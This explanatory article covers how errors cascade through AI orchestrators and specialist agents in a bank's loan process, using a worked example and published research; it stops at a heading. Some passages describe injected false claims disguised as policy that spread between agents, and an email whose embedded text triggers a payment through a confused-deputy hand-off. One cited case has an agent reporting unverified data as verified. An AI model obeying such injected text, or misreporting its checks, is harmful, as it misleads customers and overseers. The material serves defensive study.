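# Cascading failures when an AI orchestrator assigns work to other agents and to staff

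## How an AI orchestrator runs a customer process

An AI orchestrator is a software agent that manages a whole job, such as a loan application. It splits the job into tasks, assigns them to other agents or to staff, and combines the results. A few banks and other financial companies are beginning to run customer processes this way. Because the steps are closely linked, a mistake in an early step can pass through the later ones and reach the customer, and an outage at one supplier can stop several steps at once. The safety of the process therefore depends on how its parts connect as well as on how well each part works.

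### Agents and hand-offs

Every agent contains a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to answer the text it receives. On its own, the model answers a prompt and stops. An agent runs the model in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for Australia's industry department, describes a loop of three steps: plan how to make progress on the task, act with the available tools, and observe the outcome. Suppose an agent has to confirm an applicant's employer. It searches a company register, finds two firms with the same name, and searches again with the postcode. A single prompt could not produce the second search, because it depends on the results of the first.

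The language model inside an agent is called its base model, and several agents can share one. Two layers of ordinary software surround it, the harness and the scaffold. The harness runs in a loop, turning the model's text into actions, such as a database query, and feeding the results back to the model. It can contain checkpoints where an action waits for a person's approval, so a firm can limit what an agent does on its own without changing the model. The scaffold supplies tools and memory. Reid and colleagues point out that words such as "plan" and "reason" describe a pattern in the agent's output and do not imply human-like understanding.

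An orchestrator is an agent, and many of its tools are other agents. Where a simpler agent might query a database, the orchestrator sends a case file to a specialist agent, which performs one kind of task, such as a fraud check, and returns a result. A hand-off occurs whenever one agent or person passes a task, result or case file to the next. A referral is a hand-off from the orchestrator to a member of staff for work, review or approval. The workflow is the whole sequence from the customer's request to its outcome.

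### Choosing the next step

Companies used workflow software to automate this kind of process long before language models existed. A developer lays out the sequence in advance. For example, the fraud check follows intake, a fraud score above some limit stops the application, and any other score sends it to the next step. Because the design contains every path, a tester can list them and try each one, and two identical files always take the same path.

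An orchestrator starts with a goal, some instructions and a set of agents and tools, and it chooses each step after reading the latest result. For example, a self-employed applicant might upload a tax return where the form asks for payslips. Fixed workflow software sends the application to a queue for staff unless a developer has written a branch for this case. An orchestrator can pass the tax return to the agent that checks affordability and instruct it to average two years' profits. It can also ask the customer for bank statements or refer the case to a person.

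This flexibility is the reason for using an orchestrator, but it also means that nobody has written down the full set of paths, so nobody can test them all. A small difference in wording between two files can send similar applicants along different routes, one to automatic approval and the other to a reviewer.

Reid and colleagues do not count a system without a loop as an agent, even if a language model performs some of its steps. Commercial products often combine the two designs. For example, a language model may interpret what a customer wants while a fixed table determines where the request can go. This makes the system somewhat less flexible, but it lets a tester list the possible paths.

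### A loan process at an invented bank

In this example, a bank receives 1,000 loan applications a day, or 20,000 in a month of 20 working days. Each application goes through five steps. Specialist agents perform the first four, and the orchestrator performs the last.

| Step | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | Application form; uploaded payslips, bank statements and identity document | A case file: name, address, date of birth, income, debts, loan requested |
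| Identity and fraud check | Personal details in the case file; identity document; outside identity and fraud databases | Identity match or mismatch; fraud score; any warnings |
| Credit score | Case file; report from a credit reference agency | A score and the main reasons for it |
| Affordability | Income and debts in the case file; bank statements; terms of the loan | Money left each month after bills and repayments; pass or fail |
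| Decision and customer notice | Results of the other four steps; the bank's lending rules | Decision in the loan record; message to the customer |

Every later step uses the case file that the intake agent writes. The fraud check, the credit score and the affordability check do not depend on one another's results, so the orchestrator can run them in any order or at the same time. When a document looks doubtful, it might run only the fraud check to save the cost of the other two.

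The credit score usually does not come from a language model. It often comes from a conventional statistical model, which the agent calls as a tool. Such models learn from past cases with known outcomes, and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, in *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), lists credit underwriting and fraud scoring among their common uses. One of the simplest is logistic regression. It multiplies each fact about the applicant (missed payments, say, or existing debt) by a weight, adds up the results to get a total *z*, and converts the total into a probability of default:

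*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

A total of −3 gives a probability of 4.7%, and a total of −2 gives 11.9%. The bank gets the weights by fitting the formula to old loans, some repaid and some not.

The credit-score agent collects the inputs, runs the statistical model and records the score. Since the same inputs always produce the same score, the bank can check the model against old loans just as it could before it had agents, but that check does not cover the agent. If the agent enters the wrong debt figure or attaches the score to the wrong applicant, the case file will be wrong even though the model worked correctly.

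The orchestrator refers 10% of applications, or 100 a day, to staff because results conflict, a document is missing or the fraud score falls in a doubtful range. The other 900 applicants each day receive an answer that no member of staff has seen. The ten reviewers can each handle 12 cases a day, or 120 in total, so a backlog builds if the orchestrator refers more than 12% of applications.

People thus have two different jobs in the same process. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), sets out five human roles in order of increasing AI autonomy. The person operates AI as a tool, plans and acts together with it, decides on its recommendations, authorises actions it has prepared, or only observes while it acts within agreed limits. The bank's reviewers decide or authorise in the 100 referred cases, while its staff only observe the other 900.

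The bank governs every agent in this example. Reid and colleagues call this "singular governance" and treat it as the simplest of their three settings, because one organisation can inspect, change or switch off any agent. In the other two, agents from several organisations interact under shared rules, or on the open internet with no common authority. Even in the simplest setting, the bank's control has limits, since it may rent its base model and computing from outside companies.

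### Cascading and common-cause failures

In a cascading failure, a fault in one part of a workflow causes faults in other parts that depend on it. Suppose a payslip shows a monthly income of £2,400 and the intake agent writes £4,200 in the case file. The affordability agent calculates correctly from £4,200 and passes the applicant, and the orchestrator approves a loan the customer cannot repay. The intake agent's figure is the seed error, the first wrong output in the chain, and the later steps go wrong only because they rely on it.

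In a common-cause failure, several parts fail at once because they rely on the same thing, not because one passed an error to another. If the intake, fraud and affordability agents all use one base model and the company hosting it has an outage, all three stop at the same time.

The two kinds of failure need different remedies. A second reading of the payslip would catch the wrong income but wouldn't help with the outage. A standby model from another company would keep the agents running during the outage, but it would still pass along the wrong income. One incident can also involve both kinds of failure. If a shared model misreads a new payslip format, several agents may independently make the same mistake, and each agent can then pass its wrong figure on.

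Security specialists have adopted the idea of cascading failure for agent systems. OWASP (2025), best known for its lists of the most serious software security risks, includes cascading failures in its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, which drew on more than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners. In *Cascading Failures in Agentic AI*, OWASP's public draft of the entry, Henderson and Nagpal defined the risk as a "single compromised or malfunctioning agent can trigger a chain reaction of failures". The security company Tenable (2025) summarised the final version as a single error or false signal in one agent that spreads through linked agents and amplifies the damage.

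Tenable's wording is the broader of the two, since an agent that is working correctly can still receive a false signal and pass it on. Both wordings cover only agents, but the loan process also includes a statistical model, a set of records and ten reviewers, and a fault can start in or pass through any of these. Neither wording covers the outage in the example above, in which no agent causes another to fail.

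### How far financial firms have gone

In December 2025, most British banks were not yet using agents to deal with customers. Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) described banks running pilots, and the FCA's chief data officer, Jessica Rusu, expected the first consumer-facing uses to arrive "in earnest" early in 2026. Mills, writing in July 2026, found that agents had been largely absent in earlier years but that firms were now piloting and deploying them, mostly with people still involved in the decisions.

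The best evidence on how much freedom firms give their agents is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the fourth survey on the subject by the Bank and the FCA. It received answers from 196 firms, including banks, insurers and investment firms, and 105 of these completed the full questionnaire, which asked about agents in detail. Of those 105, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to do so within a year, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026).

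The answers on autonomy are much more cautious. The categories overlap, since one firm can run several kinds of agent:

| What the firm's agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy, with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with limited human involvement at the time | 2% |

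The 2% figure represents about two of the 105 firms. The most common agents were for office productivity and writing software. 16% of firms used agents for automated messages to customers, or 34% including planned deployments, so the consumer-facing uses Rusu expected had arrived, but only at a minority of firms. No more than 9% expected to let agents perform sensitive tasks such as executing trades, initiating payments or approving outcomes for customers, even including plans for the coming year.

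Lenders have long automated credit decisions with fixed rules, but agents that choose the steps and also issue the decision remain rare. The invented bank, where an orchestrator decides 900 loan applications a day, is therefore well ahead of usual practice in the UK.

Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that these figures describe the firms that took part, not the whole sector. Large firms also account for much of the activity. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), ten respondents had 43% of the AI systems reported and 62% of those that firms rated highly material to their business.

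The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed a wider and more varied group between October 2025 and January 2026. Its 628 respondents included 352 financial firms, and the rest were AI vendors and regulators. Of the financial firms, 52% were actively adopting agents, with 29% running pilots and 23% past that stage. Adoption was higher among young technology-based firms ("fintechs") than among traditional institutions, at 57% and 45%. Nearly all of the difference was in pilots, since 25% of fintechs and 23% of traditional institutions had moved beyond them.

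The gap between Cambridge's 52% and the British 80% does not measure nine months of growth, because the two surveys used different questions and respondents. The Cambridge sample was international and leaned towards smaller firms, participation was voluntary, and firms judged their own progress. Both percentages include firms that use agents of any kind, so neither shows how many orchestrators are in use. A bank whose only agent helps its programmers counts as much as one with an orchestrator and a dozen specialist agents.

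Suppliers and trade bodies describe more advanced use. The British technology association techUK presents the deployments in *Agents of Change* (2026) as live systems rather than pilots. They include agents that detect fraud during calls to contact centres. These cases are evidence that live systems exist, but little evidence of how common they are, because techUK chose them. Other uses are still being tested. According to Legal 500, Rusu told a parliamentary committee in October 2026 that applications to the FCA's testing programmes had risen by about half in a year and included several pilots in which agents make payments.

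Agibank, a bank in Brazil, uses an orchestrator called a "superagent" to handle customers' WhatsApp messages, which are in Portuguese. This account comes from the bank's supplier, Salesforce, in *Agibank connects customers to the right AI agent with Agentforce* (2026). The superagent checks each customer's identity number against the bank's records, retrieves the account details, works out what the customer wants and brings in one of six specialist agents. One of these reports on the status of loan proposals, another answers routine questions, and a third handles customers who ask to move a loan elsewhere. If a request could go to more than one place, the superagent offers the customer a numbered list. It passes conversations about fraud or compliance to a person when the bank's rules require it.

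Salesforce says specialist agents at one bank handle 70,000 inquiries a month without staff. The bank's staff were already taking more than 350,000 calls a month. In its headline figures, Salesforce presents the six agents and 11 simpler bots as already on a single system, but the text below describes a migration still under way. Salesforce does not report how often the superagent picks the wrong agent.

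Agibank's system also has a narrower role than the invented bank's. The language model interprets the message, but a table of predefined routes limits where the conversation can go. The superagent's role is to connect customers to the right service, and Salesforce does not describe it as approving loans.

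## How one wrong output spreads through the hand-offs

A nurse asks the invented bank for a loan with repayments of £350 a month. Her payslip shows basic pay of £2,300 and a regular shift allowance of £900, both after tax, so she enters a monthly income of £3,200 on the application form. The scan of the payslip is poor, and the intake agent mistakes the basic pay for the total and writes £2,300 in the case file. It adds a note that a second amount is hard to read and may be a one-off payment.

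The £2,300 income figure is the seed error. Every later step follows its instructions, but the bank still refuses a loan that the nurse can afford. The bank's rules require a probability of default below 10% and at least £200 left over each month. The nurse spends £1,650 a month on bills and £250 on existing debts. In this example, the lower income raises the credit model's total *z* from −3 to −2.

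| | Correct income | Misread income |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | £3,200 | £2,300 |
| Probability of default | 4.7% | 11.9% |
| Left each month after bills, debts and the new loan | £950 | £50 |
| Decision | Approve | Refuse |

### Why each hand-off lets the error through

After intake, the orchestrator asks the credit-score agent for a score. Its request summarises the case file in a few sentences that give the income but omit the note about the second amount. Details are easily lost in free text, because a message without required fields looks complete whatever it leaves out. One remedy is a structured form, which would at least show an empty box.

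Developers of agent software often run into lost information. Rehman, Kashif and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, collected 22,848 closed reports from 21 open-source projects and narrowed them to 944 that concerned several agents working together. Orchestration and execution was the largest category, with 22.0% of the reports, and its most common problem was faulty coordination and hand-off (62 reports). Memory and shared state made up another 14.7%, with lost context the most common complaint (42 reports). One developer wrote that "team shared context is lost whenever moving on to subsequent agent".

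These percentages are shares of reports, so they do not show how often hand-offs fail in use. They probably also understate errors that are hard to notice, because a developer notices when a process stops halfway, but nobody has a reason to report a wrong income figure that looks plausible.

The credit-score agent enters £2,300 in the statistical model and returns a probability of default of 11.9%, based on a "verified monthly income" of £2,300, although nobody has verified the income. A doubtful reading is now presented as a fact, and it looks better founded because a calculation is based on it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case of this kind, in which an agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms it was checking as verified.

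Errors also become harder to spot as they move along. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, measured this in a chain of four agents that analysed company accounts. The first agent extracted figures from official filings, the second calculated changes and ratios, the third wrote a report, and the fourth reviewed it for consistency. Each of the last three saw only the text from the agent before it. After the first step, Singh and Pawar altered 346 figures, changing money amounts by 15–40% and percentages by 3–12 points. They then asked the model GPT-4o to audit the outputs without access to the filings. It flagged 72.0% of the altered figures in the first agent's output but only 50.9% in the final report.

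Stronger models did better on the first agent's output, and the best of the five flagged 87.0%. Altered money amounts were harder to spot than altered percentages, because many of the new amounts were still believable. The nurse's £2,300 is also believable, so a reader who sees only the case file has no reason to question it.

The affordability agent has a better chance of catching the mistake, since the nurse's bank statements show £3,200 arriving every month. But its instructions are to take income from the case file and use the statements only for spending. Whoever wrote the instructions assumed intake had already checked the income. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a similar gap in a forecasting pipeline, where later stages gave a confident probability without checking that earlier stages had found any real evidence.

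A format check would not help, because £2,300 is a valid amount in the right field. *Maat* (2026), a proposal for automatic checks between agents, notes that a well-formed message can still break a rule about a price, a payout or an authorisation. It also describes how later agents may treat a wrong value or an omitted field as authoritative and build increasingly coherent work around it.

Finally, the orchestrator combines the results. It refers cases to staff when results conflict, but here they agree, since the nurse appears both likely to default and short of money. The agreement is worth little because both results use the same wrong income, but it keeps the case out of the reviewers' queue. The application form still shows £3,200, but no step compares the decision with it, and the nurse receives a message that her income is too low.

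### What studies of failed runs found

Failed runs often contain unused evidence of the error, like the nurse's form and bank statements. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs from six systems that answered questions or wrote software. In 68 runs (72%), something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. In 41 of these, an agent received the evidence as input, but no agent mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but continued as before.

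The errors tended to begin early, at a median of 18% of the way through the 88 runs that allowed the comparison. When an agent misread something it had been given, as the intake agent did, a visible failure came a median of 8.5 steps later, compared with 5 steps when an agent invented a fact. The error began with a misreading in only ten runs, so this difference may not hold more widely.

Wang and colleagues chose only failed runs, which leaves out every run where an agent noticed the evidence and recovered. The 72% therefore does not show how often agents fail to use contradicting evidence in general. A language model, Claude, did the annotation, and no group of human annotators repeated its work. Its choices were partly checked against the decisive mistakes that people had marked earlier. In 59% of the 88 runs, the starting point Claude chose was within one step of the marked mistake.

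This research builds on *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, in which Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) sorted failures from more than 1,600 records of runs on seven software frameworks into 14 types. These fall into three groups: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and weak verification. The nurse's refusal would fit at least two types, failing to ask for clarification and incomplete verification. Cemri and colleagues also found that a check against the user's high-level objective improved results. The systems they studied used models of the GPT-4o generation, so the frequencies they measured may not apply to current models, but many later researchers still use the categories.

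Wang and colleagues later showed that a failure's type does not reveal where the error started. Of the 44 runs they labelled "incorrect verification", 16 began with a wrong decision, 16 with an invented fact, 6 with a garbled hand-off, 4 with a misreading and 2 with a defective brief. Each of these origins needs a different check. In the nurse's case, a verifier that compared the decision with the lending rules would approve the refusal, because the rules do require a refusal at an income of £2,300. Only checking that income against the payslip, the form or the bank statements would reveal the mistake.

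### The arithmetic of a chain

Even reliable steps produce many errors when a process has several of them. Suppose that each of the five loan steps is right 98% of the time and that the errors are independent. The probability that all five are right is

0.98⁵ = 0.904

About 96 of the 1,000 applications the bank receives in a day contain at least one error, although no single step introduces an error into more than about 20 of them.

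Now the bank adds a check after each step that catches and corrects 70% of that step's errors. The share of applications in which a step leaves an error behind falls from 2% to 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.6%, and

0.994⁵ = 0.970

About 30 applications a day still carry an error.

The calculation assumes that all steps are equally reliable and that no later step repairs an earlier mistake. It also counts every error, even a misspelt street name that doesn't affect the decision. *Maat* offers the same formula only as an intuition, because later agents reuse earlier output and can amplify a defect. If each step still introduces an error in 20 of the 1,000 applications but the errors are not independent, the number of applications with an error can range from 20, if the same applications go wrong at every step, to 100, if no application goes wrong twice.

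The 70% catch rate is realistic for a check that compares a fresh output with its source. In another experiment, Singh and Pawar placed a simple program at each of the three hand-offs in their chain to compare the numbers with reference figures. The program at the first hand-off flagged 75.4% of the altered figures. With all three checks and corrections passed on, 16.2% of the altered figures remained in the final report, compared with 60.7% without checks.

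Repeated checks added little. The three together flagged 76.9% of the altered figures, only 1.5 points more than the first alone, so an error missed once was usually missed again. The loan calculation therefore counts only one chance to catch each error. Five independent checks, each with a 70% chance of catching the nurse's wrong income, would all miss it only 0.24% of the time, but the experiment suggests that this estimate is far too optimistic.

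Singh and Pawar also tested a single check at the end of the chain, which left 58.4% of the altered figures in place. They conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one. But their final check could only detect errors, while the checks at the hand-offs could also pass on corrections. A bank could still hold back a refusal letter if a final check flagged an error, so the comparison understates how useful a final check can be.

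### When one error becomes many

The chain calculation counts how many applications go wrong. A different calculation is needed for how many records a single error reaches. Suppose the bank copies the nurse's income into her permanent customer record. An overdraft review, a credit-card limit and a mortgage estimate may then all use £2,300, and other processes may use their results. A simple spread number describes this:

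R = later uses × share of uses that accept the error × share of errors that checks miss

Here R is the average number of new wrong records that each wrong record produces. If each record has 3 later uses, 80% of them accept the error and checks miss half, then

R = 3 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.2

The error multiplies. One wrong record leads to an average of 1.2 more, then 1.44, then 1.73, and after ten rounds of reuse about 32 records are wrong in all. If the checks miss only 30%, then

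R = 3 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.72

Each round is now smaller than the one before, and the total, including the original error, settles at

1 + 0.72 + 0.72² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.72) ≈ 3.6

With three uses and 80% acceptance, the checks have to catch more than 58% of errors to keep R below the threshold of 1.

These are averages, and chance matters most at the start. When R is 1.2, each of the three uses has a 40% chance of producing a wrong record, so the error has a 22% chance (0.6³) of disappearing in the first round. Over many rounds, it dies out in about 56% of cases and keeps growing in the rest.

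The formula assumes that uses are independent, that every round has the same three values and that the workflow has no natural end. A single loan application does end, after the case file feeds three checks and the checks feed one decision. An R above 1 therefore matters more for records that the bank keeps and reuses, such as the customer's income, than for any one application.

### A model of spread between agents

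Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, developed a more detailed model and compared it with experiments. It follows one false statement through a network of agents. The probability that agent *i* has adopted the statement by round *t* is *s*ᵢ(*t*). An agent counts as having adopted it if its output asserts the statement or would no longer hold without it. The model has two main parameters. β is the probability that one agent's output causes another to adopt the statement, and δ is the probability that an agent drops it in a given round, through correction or for some other reason. The probability changes from one round to the next as follows:

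*s*ᵢ(*t*+1) = (1 − δ) *s*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − *s*ᵢ(*t*)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β *s*ⱼ(*t*))]

The first term covers an agent that had already adopted the statement and keeps it. The second covers new adoption, and multiplies the probability that agent *i* had not yet adopted the statement by the probability that at least one of the agents *j* whose output it reads passes it on. Repetition makes adoption much more likely. If β is 0.37, an agent that reads one affected output has a 37% probability of adopting the statement, and an agent that reads three has a 75% probability (1 − 0.63³).

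While few agents have adopted the statement, the equation is nearly linear, and the statement spreads if βρ(*A*) is greater than δ. *A* is a grid with a 1 wherever one agent reads another's output and a 0 everywhere else. Its spectral radius, ρ(*A*), measures how strongly the connections feed back into one another. This gives Xie and colleagues their own spread number:

R ≈ βρ(*A*) / δ

In the loan process, the orchestrator exchanges messages with four specialist agents. For this star-shaped layout, ρ(*A*) is the square root of 4, or 2. If β is 0.2 and δ is 0.25, R is 1.6, which is above the threshold of 1, so the statement spreads. The simpler formula has the same threshold but gives a different value, because this R compares the rate of spread with the rate of recovery.

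In a chain that runs strictly one way, no output returns to an earlier agent, so ρ(*A*) and R are both zero, but an error can still pass from the first agent to the last. R indicates whether an error can sustain itself by circulating through a network, so a low value does not mean that the final answer is safe. Xie and colleagues describe R as a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

### How far planted errors travelled

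In their first experiments, Xie and colleagues put a plausible but outdated notice about a data source into the first agent's standing instructions. They tested six software frameworks, two arranged as chains, two as stars and two as meshes, in which agents broadcast to one another. In five of the six, every agent eventually adopted the notice, even in some systems with a reviewer. When the team fitted the model to the results for different layouts, δ was between 0 and 0.025, so agents almost never dropped the notice after adopting it.

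How far an error spread depended heavily on where it started. In the two star-shaped systems, an error planted in the central agent reached all the other agents, while one planted in an outer agent reached an average of only 9.7% of the others in one system and 15.9% in the other. In the loan process, the orchestrator is the central agent, and its own planning errors are a separate problem. The intake agent is not central, but it is not a typical outer agent either, because all the later steps use its case file.

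An error planted in standing instructions is unusually likely to spread, because agents are built to follow such instructions. In a second set of experiments, Xie and colleagues put a false claim in an ordinary message. It reached the final result less than 12% of the time in every combination of framework and task except one, where the rate was 46.7%. Disguising the claim as company policy or an urgent security fix raised the rate to between 77% and 100% in five frameworks, and to between 32% and 52% in the sixth.

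A misread income falls somewhere between these two experiments. It comes with no false claim to authority, and most false claims without one died out in the tests. However, the test tasks involved data analysis, mathematics and general knowledge, where a model can often recognise a false claim from its training, whereas no credit-score agent was trained on this nurse's salary. The case file is also the bank's official record, which probably gives the figure more weight than a passing remark in a message.

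### A defence that traces each claim

Xie and colleagues also built a software layer that inspects every message between the agents. It splits each message into single claims and compares them with a lineage graph, which records where earlier claims came from, which ones the layer has confirmed, and how they depend on one another. The layer lets through claims that follow from confirmed ones. If a claim contradicts a confirmed one, the layer blocks it and returns it to the sender with the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite the message.

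Many claims are neither supported nor contradicted, and the layer has three settings for these. "Speed" labels them as uncertain and forwards them. "Balanced" verifies them only when they come from influential agents, such as those that combine results. "Strict" verifies all of them. In the loan process, the claim that the nurse earns £2,300 would start out as uncertain. The speed setting would at least pass it on with the label, and the strict setting would look for evidence.

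The team compared the three settings with agents that reviewed their own work and with two existing defences, one that judges whole messages and one that restricts which agent can act next. The table gives averages over three frameworks and includes the disguised claims. Tokens are the fragments of text that suppliers count to measure and charge for the use of a model.

| Defence | Final result free of the false claim | Result also usable | Tokens per usable result | Seconds per usable result |
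|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Lineage graph, speed | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Lineage graph, balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Lineage graph, strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |
| Whole-message guard | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
| Routing guard | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 |

The two existing defences kept most false claims out of the final result, but largely by preventing the system from finishing its task. The lineage graph removes individual claims, so the rest of the work can continue. Most of its benefit came from the "speed" setting, which uses the fewest tokens. Switching to "strict" nearly tripled token use and raised the share of usable results by only 5 percentage points.

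Blocking was essential to the defence. When Xie and colleagues kept the detection but removed the blocking, only 3.1% of final results were free of the false claim, about the same as the 2.2% with no defence. A bank that only logs suspicious figures should therefore not expect logging to stop them from spreading.

The defence did worse than its average in some cases. In one of the star-shaped systems, the speed setting blocked only 58.3% of the claims disguised as company policy. Verification also relied on a knowledge base that the team had built for its own tasks. The bank has no such reference for a new customer's income, so it would have to check claims against the payslip and bank statements, which are difficult to read correctly.

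### When later steps correct errors

The chain calculation assumes that no later step repairs an earlier mistake. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) tested whether later steps do repair mistakes in practice, using 673 multiple-choice questions and a chain of three agents. A planner proposed an answer, an executor solved the question after seeing the proposal, and a critic revised the result. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro filled the roles in eight combinations. Every agent gave an answer, so Barrak could count how often an agent changed a wrong answer to a right one (a repair) or a right answer to a wrong one (a harm).

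| Model and role | Repairs | Harms |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 as executor | 10.01% | 0.25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 as critic | 3.04% | 1.90% |
| GPT-4o as executor | 2.28% | 1.33% |
| GPT-4o as critic | 5.20% | 0.89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as executor | 1.27% | 0.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as critic | 2.66% | 0.25% |

Repairs outnumber harms in every row, so the later agents helped overall. The same model could be much more useful in one role than in another. As a critic, Claude made nearly two right answers wrong for every three wrong ones it fixed.

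The repair rates look low partly because they appear to be shares of all answers, including those that were already right. Claude's 10.01% repair rate as executor matches 79 repairs in 789 attempts at one set of exam questions. At the planners' average error rates, about 160 of those attempts would have started with a wrong answer, so Claude repaired roughly half of those wrong answers. The planner's error rate determined how much there was to repair, and it ranged from under 1% to 40%, depending on the model and the questions.

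Barrak also found that a structured hand-off raised accuracy by as much as 36 points in one combination but made almost no difference in several others. The models tested are no longer current, and loan files are messier than the multiple-choice questions used in the tests.

Barrak's executor and critic could both read the original question. The later agents in Singh and Pawar's chain had no access to the company filings, and most of the altered figures survived when there were no checks. The tasks and models also differed, but access to the original material is a likely reason for the difference in results.

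Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison in *From Local Errors to System Failures*. They ran question-answering tasks through six arrangements of agents, using three Qwen models. In some runs they put an error in one agent's input, and in others in the input that all the agents shared. An error at one agent lowered the accuracy of the final answers by about 2 to 4 points on average, while an error in the shared input lowered it by 16 to 27 points. When only one agent had the false information, the others could still work from a correct version of the task.

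The error in the nurse's recorded income is the more damaging kind because her case file is a shared input. A mistaken warning from the fraud agent would be closer to the less damaging kind, since the credit-score and affordability agents do not use it.

Yu and colleagues also measured how much of a received error each agent passed on, and combined these measurements along the connections between agents to predict which conditions would suffer most. These predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured results, where 1 is a perfect match. A direct estimate from the initial error to the final answer had a correlation of 0.47. This suggests that a bank could replace the flat 80% acceptance rate in the spread calculation with a measured value for each step.

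Errors are common even in runs that end well. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied debates in which several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own. Of 500 debates that reached the right answer, 91.2% contained at least one error. Faulty reasoning appeared in 35% of successful debates and 35% of failed ones. The largest difference was that agents held on to a wrong understanding of the question in 8% of successful debates and 60% of failed ones. Some of this gap follows from the definitions, because a debate that ends with the wrong answer has failed to recover.

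The comparison between set-ups is more useful for design. On questions that required facts from several documents, giving the agents a search tool cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Increasing the number of agents from three to seven made no significant difference. These agents were debating, not passing work along a chain, but a second source of information would also help in the nurse's case. An affordability agent would find the missing £900 if it compared the case file with the salary payments on her bank statements, whereas an extra agent that read only the case file would have nothing to compare it with.

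## Failures that begin with the orchestrator

In the nurse's case, the mistake was already in the case file when the orchestrator asked for a credit score. The seed error can also be in one of the orchestrator's own decisions. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) reviews 84 papers and systems and divides the orchestrator's work into five decisions: when to start another agent, which agent gets the task, what to tell it, how to combine the results, and when to stop. All five can go wrong in the loan process.

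### Splitting the job and assigning the tasks

Suppose 150 of the bank's 1,000 daily applications come from existing customers who want to increase a loan. Because these customers passed an identity check when they joined, the orchestrator leaves the identity and fraud check out of its plan. The credit scores and affordability results look good, so it approves the loans. A criminal who had taken over a customer's account would get the money too. The omission affects 3,000 applications a month and is hard to notice because the skipped check produces no warnings.

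It is also hard to train away. Developers can reward an agent for good results, but a decision not to call an agent produces no result to judge. Zhang found no training method that deals with this problem.

The orchestrator must also choose who does each task. The bank wants a reviewer to see every applicant who owns the company that pays them, because such people can set their own salaries. The orchestrator looks for "self-employed" on the form, but many company directors tick "employed", so it handles them like any other employee. If 15 such directors apply each working day, 300 a month miss the review.

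A mistake by the orchestrator therefore affects more cases than most mistakes by a specialist. An affordability agent that makes random errors in 2% of cases would get about 6 of those 300 wrong, while the routing rule misroutes all 300, even if many of the loans turn out to be sound. A specialist can also repeat an error, for example by always misreading one payslip format, but the other checks on those cases still run, whereas a routing mistake can remove a check altogether.

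*OrchestraBench* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared routing methods on 26 task descriptions. The labels attached to the task matched what it needed in 16 cases and were missing or misleading, like the box the directors ticked, in the other 10. A rule that used only labels and keywords got all of the first 16 right and none of the other 10. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which read the descriptions, got all 26 right. A simple program that compared the words in each description with standard examples also got the 10 harder cases right, so reading the description mattered more than using a language model. The team designed those 10 as a worst case for keyword rules, so such rules will usually do better than 0%.

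### Deciding what each agent receives

An applicant uploads statements from two bank accounts. The orchestrator forwards only those for the account that receives her salary, so the affordability agent doesn't see that she pays £400 a month to another lender from the other account. The agent calculates that she would have £450 left each month and passes her. She would actually have £50, which is below the bank's £200 minimum. An orchestrator that always forwards only the "main" account repeats this mistake for every applicant with two accounts.

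The damage can be greater when the orchestrator writes one summary and sends it to every specialist. The summary is then a shared input, and Yu and colleagues found that an error in a shared input was far more harmful than an error at one agent. Even the largest of their three models, which was the most accurate with clean inputs, lost 21 to 33 percentage points of accuracy when the shared input contained an error.

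### Delegated authority

A request from the orchestrator also carries authority. Suppose only the fraud agent can clear a fraud warning. An applicant uploads a letter stating that the bank has already resolved the warning about his address, and the orchestrator asks the fraud agent to clear it. The fraud agent gets nearly all its work from the orchestrator and treats every request as approved, so it clears the warning. The orchestrator has used the fraud agent to do something it had no permission to do itself.

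Security specialists call this the "confused deputy" problem. Reid and colleagues note that it can also arise without AI, in many processes where one party can delegate tasks to another. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives an example. A user authorises an orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text that asks for a payment. The orchestrator passes the request to a finance agent without specifying that the task is read-only. The payment tool receives a valid credential and carries out the request. It can confirm which agent is calling, but not whether the user authorised the payment.

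How far the failure spreads depends on what the specialist can do and how often the orchestrator repeats the request. An orchestrator that accepts forged letters as proof will clear every warning that comes with one, unless the bank limits what the orchestrator's requests can authorise.

### Combining the results

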